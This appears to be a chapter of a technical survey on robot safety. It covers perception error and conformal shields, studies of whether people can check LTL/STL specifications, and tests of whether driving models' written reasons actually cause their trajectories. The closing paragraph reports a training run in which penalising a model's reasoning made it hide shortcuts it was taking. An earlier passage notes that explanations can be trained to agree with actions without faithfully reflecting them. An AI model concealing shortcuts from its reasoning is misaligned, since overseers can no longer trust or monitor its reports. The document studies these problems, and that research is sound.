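The first section mentioned skills that predict their own effects, which Quartey calls PACTS. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) describes each skill as a generative model that refines random noise into a short sequence of movements and a score from 0 to 1 for each proposition at each future step. The model generates the movements and scores together because there may be several ways to move an object, with different results. A separate predictor could forecast the result of one way while the robot carried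 out another.

After each movement, the software converts the scores for the next step to true or false, using 0.5 as the threshold, and gives them to the planner as the current state. In one simulated test, a robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push a block through. Someone closed the barrier halfway. The predicted propositions changed once the new images came in, and the planner had the robot press the button again.

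In this two-dimensional task, the best version of PACTS matched the simulator's record of the propositions 93.8% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a separate predictor. In more realistic kitchen and coffee-making simulations, PACTS was more accurate in two of four configurations and less accurate in the other two. Accuracy at this level may be enough to notice a closed barrier, because the system can try again with the next image, but it would be far too low for the forklift ban. The planner receives a forecast made before the movement, so anything unexpected during the movement can appear only in later predictions.

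### REALM: a map that follows the robot's own changes

LIMP assumes that nothing moves after the robot has made its map, which stops being true as soon as the robot puts something down. REALM keeps one three-dimensional model of the scene, made of millions of small coloured blobs, and updates it after every planned action. It then uses the updated model to rebuild everything needed for the next instruction, including object locations and obstacles.

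Quartey tested REALM on a model of a real garden made up of about 6.1 million blobs. The first instruction was to move a ball from under a table to a spot beside a conifer, and the second was to put the same ball on the table. The software had to determine which blobs belonged to the ball. An earlier selection rule chose 724, including parts of the table and ground that would have moved with the ball. A stricter rule reduced this to 254. REALM moved those blobs to the planned position, used an image-generation model to fill in what the ball had covered, and planned the second task from the updated model. It located the ball within 2 centimetres of the predicted position and 3.7 metres from the original one.

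The 2-centimetre result shows only that REALM keeps its own records consistent. The robot's movements were simulated. REALM had already placed the ball in the updated model, and the detector found it in pictures rendered from that model. If a real gripper had dropped the ball under the table, the pictures would have looked the same. Quartey acknowledges this and writes that a physical robot would need new observations to correct the model after a failed grasp or a slip.

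### Acting on uncertain labels

A control layer can account for the detector's uncertainty by having the detector return a set of possible answers instead of a single label. The set is calibrated with conformal prediction, which the section on translation applied to formulas. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that permits an action only if it would be permitted in every state in the set. The test case is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. If the network returns several possible distances from the centre line and several possible headings, the shield checks every combination. The forklift robot would enter only if "no forklift" were the only answer in the set.

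The set is guaranteed to contain the true state with a chosen probability at each observation, provided new images come from the same source as the calibration images. This guarantee applies to single steps, so the risk of at least one failure grows over a run. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested such shields over 20 steps. If the set contains the true state with 99.5% probability at each step, the chance that it fails at least once in 20 steps can be as high as 10%.

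The guarantee is also an average over all images. If forklifts appear in 1% of them, a detector that always reports "no forklift" is right 99% of the time but misses every forklift. To get a guarantee for images with forklifts, the engineers would have to calibrate separately on those images.

A simpler approach is to choose labels that err on the safe side. For the entry ban, this means setting *forklift* to true at the slightest suspicion that one is present. *Pump*, which records that a job is done, should be set to true only when the evidence is clear. With measured quantities, the engineers can add a margin. If the rule is to stay 2 metres from people, a robot that keeps its distance reading above 2.3 metres provably obeys it, provided the reading is never off by more than 0.3 metres.

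Averaging confidences can let a robot cross something it should never cross. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) proposes a design for outdoor robots in which a vision-language model gives each pixel a confidence for labels such as "tree" and "grass". The cost of crossing a pixel is the sum of each label's cost multiplied by its confidence. If a tree costs 100 and grass costs 1, a pixel that is 10% likely to be a tree and 90% likely to be grass costs 10.9, and the planner may accept this to avoid a longer detour. That is sensible if the robot should only prefer to avoid trees, but not if it must never cross one. The design therefore also checks candidate paths against STL rules, though those rules still depend on what the model recognizes.

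Error rates are also uncertain. If the forklift detector missed 2 of 200 test forklifts, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one miss in the next 200 encounters ranges from roughly 20% to over 99%.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use such intervals to bound the final result. Their example is a car that brakes for an obstacle. In one of their tests, the simulated detector had a detection rate of 18% at 50 metres and 88% at 15 metres. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bands and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. With 20 bands and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%. They then widen every interval, because the detection rate also changes within a band.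 From these intervals, a model checker that accepts ranges of probabilities computes the lowest and highest chance that the car stops in time.

They prove that the true chance lies in this range with the chosen confidence. In the tests with the simulated detector, it did for every band width, but without the widening step it did only for very narrow bands. The proof assumes that the widening is large enough, and they estimate the amount needed from a fitted curve. Their model also assumes that the detector has an independent chance of recognizing an obstacle at every time step. If an obstacle is so unusual that the network fails to recognize it in any frame, this assumption doesn't hold and the computed range could be too optimistic.

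Engineers can also monitor the assumptions. Some monitors flag images unlike those in the training data, but Cleaveland and colleagues note that these monitors do not guarantee correct predictions on the images they leave unflagged. The warehouse could also add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate in the floor of the bay, and have the robot stop and call someone if the plate and the camera disagree. If each missed 1% of forklifts independently, both would miss the same one once in 10,000 encounters, and the chance of this happening at least once in 200 encounters would be about 2%. But if a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also disables the plate, such as a power fault, the chance is at least 18%. Quartey likewise warns that several components may agree because they make the same mistake.

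### From simulation to hardware

All these methods need examples with known answers, which are easy to get in simulation. A simulator's state includes whether the barrier is open, so Quartey could score PACTS at every step. For a real robot arm that packed coloured cubes, people had to mark the propositions in the recordings by hand, and the dissertation reports a demonstration without scores.

However, simulated examples do not satisfy the conditions of the guarantees. A detector calibrated on rendered forklifts has a guarantee only for rendered forklifts. Real forklifts have dirt on them and cast different shadows, so the calibration no longer applies, and nobody can compute how far off it is without real images. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one forklift in 3,900, the engineers would need to test it on about 11,700 real forklifts without a miss. At 20 a day, that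 takes about a year and seven months, and a new camera or forklift model could mean starting again.

Kim and colleagues say the field still needs safety evidence that carries over from simulation to reality. They add that errors in long tasks often surface late. A robot that picks the wrong object early may appear to work normally until it touches something, so a short physical test can miss a mistake that would show up over a long shift.

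### Does grounding make the guarantees hollow?

If the camera misses one forklift in a hundred, a proof about the controller seems irrelevant, because the robot is only as safe as its camera. The proof may even do harm if a manager hears "formally verified" and stops worrying about the pallets. A vision-language-action model with the same camera would miss the same forklifts, and nobody would have to write a specification for it.

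This is right about what the guarantee covers, but LIMP's results suggest that the formal part adds something. All three systems in that comparison used the same software to find objects, and the one with a formula and an automaton succeeded about twice as often on the hardest instructions. Perfect perception would not have fixed a plan that visits places in the wrong order. In the warehouse, a proof rules out the controller's own decisions as a cause of forbidden entry, as long as the labels are right.

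Explicit propositions also make the remaining error easier to find. After an incident, an engineer can compare the log with the video and see that *forklift* was false at step 1 while a forklift was in the picture. They can then test the detector on thousands of stored images without moving the robot, and improve it without redoing the proof. If a vision-language-action model had been driving, the engineer couldn't tell from the log whether it missed the forklift or recognized it and failed to follow the word "never".

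The error rate for a proposition can be measured only if people agree on whether the proposition is true. They can agree from a picture on whether a forklift is in the bay, but they may not agree on whether a patient is correctly dressed. A person could check each of LIMP's matches against the room, because the system records which object it matched to each description and where. However, the published evaluations give no separate figure for how often those matches were right.

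## Whether people can check a formal specification

Even with a perfect forklift detector, somebody would still have to decide whether G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → X ¬bay) is the rule the warehouse needs. Advocates of formal specifications often argue that people can judge this well because every symbol has a defined meaning, whereas hardly any of the millions of numbers in a neural network mean anything on their own.

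Checking a specification can involve three tasks. *Reading* a rule is stating what it requires. *Predicting* its consequences is working out whether it allows unwanted behaviour. *Auditing* is deciding whether a recorded run obeyed it. A manager who can correctly state what the entry ban requires may still not realise that it allows a robot to stay in the bay when a forklift drives in.

### Predicting what a rule allows

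Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested prediction on 62 adults, 13 of whom they classed as familiar with formal methods. The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid, which the blue team wins if its agents avoid the stationary red agents and bring the flag home. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL rule for the blue team's movements, and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, no plan can obey it, or some plan that obeys it loses.

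On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the rules in the pool guaranteed a win, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Most of the participants' answers were right when a rule guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A warehouse manager could make the same mistake with the entry ban by considering only run A, in which the robot waits until the forklift has gone, and not a run in which the forklift arrives after the robot.

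The participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, which spelled out every symbol, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28). Participants were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right, so their confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

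Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures directly to real robots, because the game was new to everyone, whereas a warehouse manager knows the bay and the drivers. Knowing the setting may help less than one would hope, though. They cite experiments by Rick Vinter with Z, another formal specification language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned familiar things. A label like *forklift* makes a formula easier to read, but it may also lead the reader to assume that the formula requires whatever a sensible rule about forklifts would.

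Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. Three supported the claim by citing research on people, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

Making people work through examples before they answer might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 participants and a similar game. The only answers this time were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A control group answered straight away. Two other groups had to draw paths for the robot first. To answer "valid", they had to draw three paths that obeyed the rule and won, and to answer "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed the rule and lost. In one of these groups, a monitor rejected any path that broke the rule.

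The control group was right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the group that drew paths without a monitor and 67% for the group with the monitor. These differences are not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. The groups, with about 15 people each, were too small to rule out a gain of ten percentage points, but 67% accuracy would be a poor basis for approving a robot's rules. Unlike in the earlier study, people did about equally well on valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve may depend on how the question is asked.

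Without the monitor, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But when a rule was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. A careful person can draw all three winning paths correctly and still approve a bad rule, because another path might lose. One participant had a more promising strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which amounts to searching for a counterexample, as a model checker does.

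### Reading and writing a rule

Reading seems easier than predicting, but people still make mistakes. In a 2014 study of the Z notation that Siu and colleagues cite, students in a specification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied how well students and researchers understand LTL. Over four rounds, they separately tested translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and matching formulas with traces. Participants made the most errors when writing formulas. This supports letting software write them, but a person who would have written the wrong formula may also accept that formula from a language model.

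Readers can try one of the misconceptions on themselves. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk from March 2026, use the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination." A simple translation is

motor U arrived

Suppose the robot arrives at step 3 and the motor is on at every step, including all those after arrival. Does this run satisfy the formula?

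The formula motor U arrived, read as "the motor is on until the robot arrives", requires the motor to be on before the robot arrives and allows it to be on or off afterwards. Many people expect the motor to stop on arrival because "until" often suggests this in English, though not always. For example, a robot that "won't leave the dock until its battery is full" need not leave as soon as the battery is full. Engineers who want the motor off on arrival have to write motor U (arrived ∧ ¬motor), and even this formula allows the motor to start again one step later.

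### Judging a single run

An auditor considers only one run, not every run that a rule allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers that Greenman's participants gave about single traces and found a higher success rate than in their own experiment, though Greenman's participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. These participants were better at recognising traces that satisfied a formula than traces that broke it. In one round, their answers about traces that broke the formula were not significantly more often right than wrong. Missing a violation is the more worrying error, because an auditor's main job is to find violations.

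Henkel, Hauff and colleagues ran a similar test with controlled English in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*. They showed 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, sentences such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". For each of 17 sentence patterns, participants judged whether each of four timing diagrams, which plot when R and S are true, satisfied the sentence. The 26 people with no training in the language were right 75% of the time and the ten with some training 79%, which is not a significant difference. Experience with formal logic was a much better predictor of accuracy (a correlation of 0.65).

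The team deliberately chose many difficult cases, so error rates on ordinary requirements should be lower. Almost everyone understood "it is always the case that R holds". But 36% thought that "if R holds, then S holds as well" forbids S from holding when R does not. Given the warehouse rule "if a forklift is in the bay, then the warning light is on", they would report a violation if the light was on in an empty bay.

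Participants did worst on sentences that begin "once R becomes satisfied" when R was already true at the start of the diagram. Formally, R has not *become* true, so the sentence requires nothing yet. Between 11% and 17% of participants got this right, depending on the question. The others apparently assumed that R had been false just before the diagram began. The controlled language FRETISH uses the opposite convention. Its formula for "if" treats a condition that is true at step 0 as having just become true. This matters for audits because a log often starts when a condition is already true, such as a forklift being in the bay.

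### Choosing a rule by judging runs

Siu and colleagues suggested asking people which of several rules is right, rather than whether a single rule is right, and showing them example runs. Some newer tools do both. They generate several candidate formulas and ask the user to judge example runs, so the user doesn't have to read the formulas.

Suppose a translator has produced both bans from the manager's order, with Φ₁ as the entry ban and Φ₂ as the presence ban. A model checker can search for a run that satisfies

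(Φ₁ ∧ ¬Φ₂) ∨ (¬Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)

Such a run is a *distinguishing trace*, because exactly one of the two formulas allows it. Runs C and D from the section on translation are examples. Only the entry ban allows run C, where a forklift joins the robot and the robot then leaves, and only the presence ban allows run D, where the robot enters just as the forklift leaves. The manager can say whether each run is acceptable without knowing any logic.

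Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that shows the user two such runs at a time. If the user accepts a run, every candidate that allows it gets a vote in favour and every candidate that forbids it gets a vote against. If the user rejects a run, the candidates that allow it get a vote against, but the others gain nothing, so no formula can win merely because the user disliked the alternatives. Two votes against eliminate a candidate. These are the possible results after the manager has judged runs C and D:

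| Manager's answers | Entry ban | Presence ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts C, rejects D | 1 for | 2 against | Entry ban chosen |
| Rejects C, accepts D | 2 against | 1 for | Presence ban chosen |
| Accepts both | 1 for, 1 against | 1 for, 1 against | PICK shows another pair |
| Rejects both | 1 against | 1 against | PICK shows another pair |

A manager who keeps accepting both kinds of run will eliminate both bans. This is a useful result, because it shows that neither formula is what she wants. She may mean that the robot must not drive in on a forklift, but doesn't mind if one joins it later:

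G((¬bay ∧ X bay) → X ¬forklift)

The first row of the table can be misleading. A manager who wants the robot to leave promptly whenever a forklift appears (the exit rule from earlier sections) would also accept run C and reject run D. PICK would then choose the entry ban, and the robot could stay beside the pump with the forklift. A run in which the robot stays would reveal the mistake, but PICK selects runs that separate its candidates, so the manager may never see such a run unless the exit rule is one of the candidates. To get a wider range of candidates, PICK's developers suggest sampling several language models or altering a formula to reflect known misconceptions, such as the one about "until".

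Prasad and colleagues found that PICK significantly improved people's accuracy with two other formal languages, one for text patterns and one for access permissions. With LTL, it enabled novices to match participants who had training, though people trained in LTL also make mistakes. The candidates in the LTL study came from people's answers in the research on misconceptions, so the mistakes were realistic. According to the March talk, participants judged a median of 13 runs with nine candidates, 10 with seven, and 8 with three.

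### How many runs a person has to judge

A warehouse with twenty rules would need 260 judgements, at 13 per rule. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, which reduces this work in two ways.

One approach first has a language model split the requirement into parts and translate each into FRETISH. The user then judges short traces for one part at a time. These traces contain 3.3 variables on average. For a phrase like "exceeding sensor limits", the candidate translations might be "upon limit" and "whenever limit", which differ in whether the obligation arises once or at every step.

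ARTEMIS also looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so either answer eliminates about half of them. In one example with nine candidates, three traces were enough, while comparing candidates in pairs could have taken eight. Across five sets of real requirements, including some for a lung ventilator and an autopilot, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces, and LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares pairs, needed up to 93.

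The team simulated the user by checking each trace against an expert's formula, so this comparison doesn't account for people misreading traces. If a person judges each trace correctly 90% of the time, independently, the chance of getting all 11 right is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. In ARTEMIS, a single wrong answer can eliminate the correct formula. PICK requires two votes against a formula to eliminate it, which gives some protection from slips but also means more runs to judge.

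The correct formula may also be missing from the candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced no plausible formula in 1,000 attempts. A current model would probably fail less often. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates before counting traces, which nobody could do for a new requirement.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, generate candidates without a language model. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far, which can mean 5.1 million candidates. By their measure, the exit rule has size five and the entry ban size seven. Their experiments included formulas of size seven, so a search up to that size would cover both. After ten initial traces, the program needed an average of 6.2 more to identify the intended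 formula. It succeeded for all 36 formulas in the test when it compared every rival.

The user can also give a hint in ordinary language. In one example, a robot had to deliver each object before picking up the next. The hint that a delivery should follow a pickup reduced the number of traces the user had to judge from 20 to 16. But Roy and Huang simulated the user too, so it is still unknown how well a person would cope with 16 judgements in a row.

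### Questions and explanations in English

Another approach is to ask about the wording of the order. For the forklift order, a good question would be whether the robot must leave if a forklift drives in beside it. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates such questions. The system first looks for missing information, such as a time limit or a number, and then for ambiguous phrases.

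In their main example, the requirement is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much x₂ should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers 0.5, and the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The system then produces

F<sub>[10,150]</sub>(x₁ > 0.2) → G<sub>[0,30]</sub>(x₂ < 0.5)

In this formula, the 30 seconds begin at time 0 instead of when x₁ exceeds 0.2, and x₂ has to stay below 0.5 instead of falling by 0.5. The questions were sensible and the answers clear, but the formula doesn't match the answers. A user who only answered the questions wouldn't notice the mismatch, so questions about the wording can't replace checking the finished formula.

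Fang and colleagues report that their system clarified 93.8% of defective requirements. The ten people who answered its questions all had at least three years' experience with STL, so the figure doesn't show how well a warehouse manager would do. The team also gave three computer science students some basic training and asked them to find the defects. The students were right about missing information 79% of the time and about ambiguity 72% of the time. The system's detectors scored 91% and 93% on the same benchmark, but they had been trained on similar examples.

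The 2023 tool *nl2spec*, by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, pairs each phrase of the English with its piece of the formula, so that a user can correct one piece without rewriting the rest. A language model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which requires both to hold all the time. Changing the piece for "b holds as well" to "→ b" fixed it. On 36 difficult sentences from five experts, such corrections raised the share of correct formulas from 44% to 86%. The developers made the corrections themselves and could compare the results with the experts' formulas, so they tested how easily a known error can be repaired, not whether a user would notice it.

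Language models can also explain a finished formula. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025) reports an exploratory classroom study in which students learned LTL and then interpreted formulas with and without explanations from a language model. The team revised its prompt after the study, so the students used explanations from an earlier version.

An explanation can help a person read a rule, but it can also bring back the ambiguity that the formula removed. A language model could reasonably explain the entry ban as "The robot must never enter the bay while a forklift is in it." The manager would recognise her own order and approve the explanation, whichever rule she had in mind. An explanation would be more useful if it included a case she might not have thought of, such as "If a forklift arrives while the robot is inside, the robot may stay."

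### Auditing a real log

None of these studies asked people to audit the log of a real machine. Henkel's timing diagrams covered about five seconds and ARTEMIS's traces averaged about three steps, while a robot's log for one shift can have many thousands of steps. Software can check a log of that length against a formula exactly, but a person must still decide whether each violation matters. Under the presence ban, for example, a monitor would report run C, and the auditor would have to notice that the forklift had arrived second. PICK's users made similar judgements, so there is better evidence that people can make them than that people can predict everything a rule allows.

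The auditor will not see behaviour that a wrong rule permits, because the monitor does not report it. Under the entry ban, the robot could stay beside the pump with a forklift there every day without causing an alert. Engineers could find such cases by checking the same log against the presence ban and the exit rule. They could then ask the manager about the runs on which the verdicts differ. These runs would be distinguishing traces from her own warehouse, and she could judge them from the video.

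## Whether a system's explanation shows why it acted

A log and a video show the manager what the robot did, but she may also want to know why. Suppose the inspection robot stops at the threshold and displays the message "Waiting because a forklift is in the bay". She can see a forklift there, but something else may have stopped the robot.

Engineers use the word "explanation" for at least three things:

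- A *rule log* is the entry that a control layer writes when one of its rules takes effect. It contains the labels at that moment, the proposed command and what the layer did with it.
- A *rationale* is text that a language model writes about an action. If the model writes it beforehand, the text may influence the action. If the model writes it afterwards, it cannot have done so, though it may still be accurate.
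- A *tested counterfactual claim* states that the machine would have acted differently without the stated reason, and comes with a trial in which somebody removed that reason.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the decision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives a test for a car that changes lanes and cites an obstruction as the reason. If the explanation is faithful, the car should drive straight on when the obstruction is removed. The paper separates faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which improves performance but may not reflect how the model chose the action.

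### A true reason that did not stop the robot

Suppose a pallet is lying across the threshold, and the robot's ordinary obstacle avoidance stops it there. The table compares a robot that obeys the forklift ban with one whose ban has a fault, so that only obstacles stop it:

| Forklift in the bay | Pallet in the way | Robot with a working ban | Robot with a faulty ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Waits | Waits |
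| No | Yes | Waits | Waits |
| Yes | No | Waits | Drives in |
| No | No | Drives in | Drives in |

The manager saw the situation in the top row, where both robots wait and could display the same true message. The faulty robot becomes dangerous when someone clears the pallet away.

Removing only the forklift does not reveal the fault, because the pallet still stops both robots. It could also mislead her about the working robot, which would have waited for the forklift even without the pallet. When either of two causes is enough to produce an effect, removing only one of them changes nothing. To tell the two robots apart, she has to remove the pallet and leave the forklift at a safe distance.

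A rule log is better evidence than the system's explanation if the code that blocks the command also writes the log entry. An entry showing that *forklift* was true and that the layer replaced "enter" with "stop" would establish that the ban on entering took effect. But the log cannot show whether the detector's *forklift* label was correct.

### SafeTap's generated sentences about recorded corrections

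SafeTap, the shielded walking robot described earlier, combines a log with a rationale. When the shield changes a command, a second language model receives the original command, the proposed and corrected actions, the rule that applied and the relevant readings. It uses these to generate a sentence for the user. In one example, the user asks the robot to gallop forward quickly, and the shield switches it to a trot at moderate speed. The generated explanation is that the ground is slippery and galloping at high speed could make the robot unstable.

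The correction and the rule are recorded, so anyone can check the sentence against them. The formula only relates terrain to speed or gait, so the remark about instability is the model's account of why such a rule makes sense. The rule also does not fully explain the correction, because a speed cap of 3 on slippery ground allows 3, 2, 1 or 0, and a separate function in the shield picks one of them.

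Rodríguez and Sánchez also gave these sentences to the language model that plans the robot's movements. Over episodes of 10,000 steps, the average number of repeated unsafe proposals fell from 42 to 17. This shows that the sentences helped the planner, but not that every detail in them was true. A bare copy of the rule might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

### How Alpamayo writes a reason and plans a path

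Vision-language-action models for driving often have no separate rules, so they have no rule log. Some write a rationale instead. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a "chain of causation", a short text linking a driving decision, such as slowing down, to its causes, such as a pedestrian on a crossing.

A language model reads the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the text. A second network, the *action expert*, then starts from random numbers and refines them into a trajectory for about the next six seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can access everything the language model has stored about the images, the motion and the text. It can therefore plan a path from the images without using the text.

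The training examples also encourage the model to write as an observer would. Human annotators or GPT-5, not the drivers, wrote the reasons for decisions in recorded drives. They could use only the two seconds before a decision as evidence for its causes, but they identified the decision from what the driver did next. The reasons are therefore informed guesses about why the driver made the decision.

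Nvidia measures agreement between text and trajectory with fixed rules. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The score is 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they disagree or the software cannot interpret the text. The team tried several kinds of further training on a small version of the model:

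| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Agreement with trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Plus a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Plus rewards for good reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Plus rewards for good reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

When the model was rewarded only for its reasoning, its explanations improved by nearly half but matched the car's movement less closely. Someone who judged it by its explanations alone would therefore have chosen the version whose driving matched them least.

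An agreement score cannot show that the text caused the movement. A robot waiting behind a pallet would score 1 for the explanation "I am waiting", even if that text had no effect on its movement. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change the text or the scene.

### The reasoning-planning disconnect

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 examples and varied what each model received and wrote. They scored the plans over three seconds, both against recorded human driving ("open loop") and with the plan steering a simulated car ("closed loop"):

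| Model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning; has images and data on its speed, past motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same inputs, writes no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, but no data on speed, past motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores hardly changed, at 92.39 and 92.17. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

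The model in the third row did as well as the others, even though it receives no images and so cannot detect a red light. A car's motion often changes little over three seconds, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent path. Because the test hardly requires seeing the road, it may not require reasoning about it either.

In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but did not change the images. In every output they inspected, the text still gave the correct reasons for going in one direction while the plan went in the other.

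The team also measured the share of the planning step's attention that went to each kind of input. In the final layer, about 27% went to the data on speed, motion and route, 19% to the generated reasoning and under 2% to the images. These shares are weaker evidence than the interventions, because an input can receive attention and still have little effect on the network's output.

### Changing the model's own words

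In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four existing models without retraining them. They let a model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan again with the same images, motion data and random seed. They then measured the average distance between the new and original trajectories. Any edit might disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the change caused by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

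These are the effects as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. The ORION figures come from a different dataset:

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

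AutoVLA's trajectory changed more when the text was missing than when it contained the wrong decision. The model seems to need some text but to depend little on its content. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text made almost no difference, while a false decision moved the trajectory noticeably. The two Alpamayo models share a design, but 1.5 had further training, which according to *VLADriveBench* (2026) was meant to align its reasoning with its actions. That training is a likely reason for its greater sensitivity to content.

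The 19% figure is relative to the effect of blanking every camera, which is such a drastic change that a low percentage need not mean a weak effect. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did. That average does not distinguish sideways shifts from forward ones. A sideways shift of 2.1 metres could put the car in the next lane, whereas the same shift forwards is about 0.15 seconds of driving at 50 km/h.

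If editing the text rarely changes the driving, that can be good for safety. When someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", a car that relies on its cameras should still stop. The model also would not have written the edited text for that scene, and it may respond to such text differently than to its own. The results therefore count against the claim that the text explains the driving, but they do not show that the driving is bad.

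Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited text with unedited trajectories. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The figures were 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both close to chance. This measure may be too strict for small manoeuvres, because a car that edges left around a parked truck can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. Unlike Nvidia's agreement score, it also leaves out speed and scenes where the car goes straight.

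AutoVLA's results show why testing whether an explanation matches an action is not enough to establish that it caused the action. The model's text and trajectory agreed on direction more than 90% of the time, yet negating the text barely changed the trajectory. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as well as images, and an instruction such as "turn left" could produce both the text and the turn.

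### Removing the thing the model named

The closest match to the warehouse test removes the stated reason from the scene. Manalu and colleagues took the object a model had named, erased it and its shadow and reflections from the camera images, and ran the model again. They prepared 425 such cases for three of the models. In the cases they evaluated, the new text never described the erased object as still present, so the text did depend on what was in the images.

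The trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to edge right around a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would edge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The team gives examples of such mismatches but no overall rate.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objects that affect the car now from those that could. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian standing by the crossing and a parked vehicle. The light is an active cause. The pedestrian is dormant, because the car should act differently if the pedestrian stepped into the road. The parked vehicle is a distractor. An explanation that mentioned all three could be accurate in every detail without identifying why the car proceeded.

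One study asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better were not measurably better at adjusting their trajectories to the imagined change. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate link, but a good answer to a "why" question is a poor substitute for testing how the model drives.

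### Training on the explanation can hide the problem

Developers can train a system's explanations to agree with its actions, since that agreement is measurable. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a model for roadworks that declares a manoeuvre and then outputs a trajectory. A reward for matching the declared direction to the curve of the path raised the agreement score from 80.2 to 100.0. This makes the declaration useful as a signal of where the car is about to go, like an indicator, but even a perfect score does not show why the car is turning. Training can also reach a perfect score by changing the declarations instead of the driving.

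Penalizing the text carries a greater risk. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

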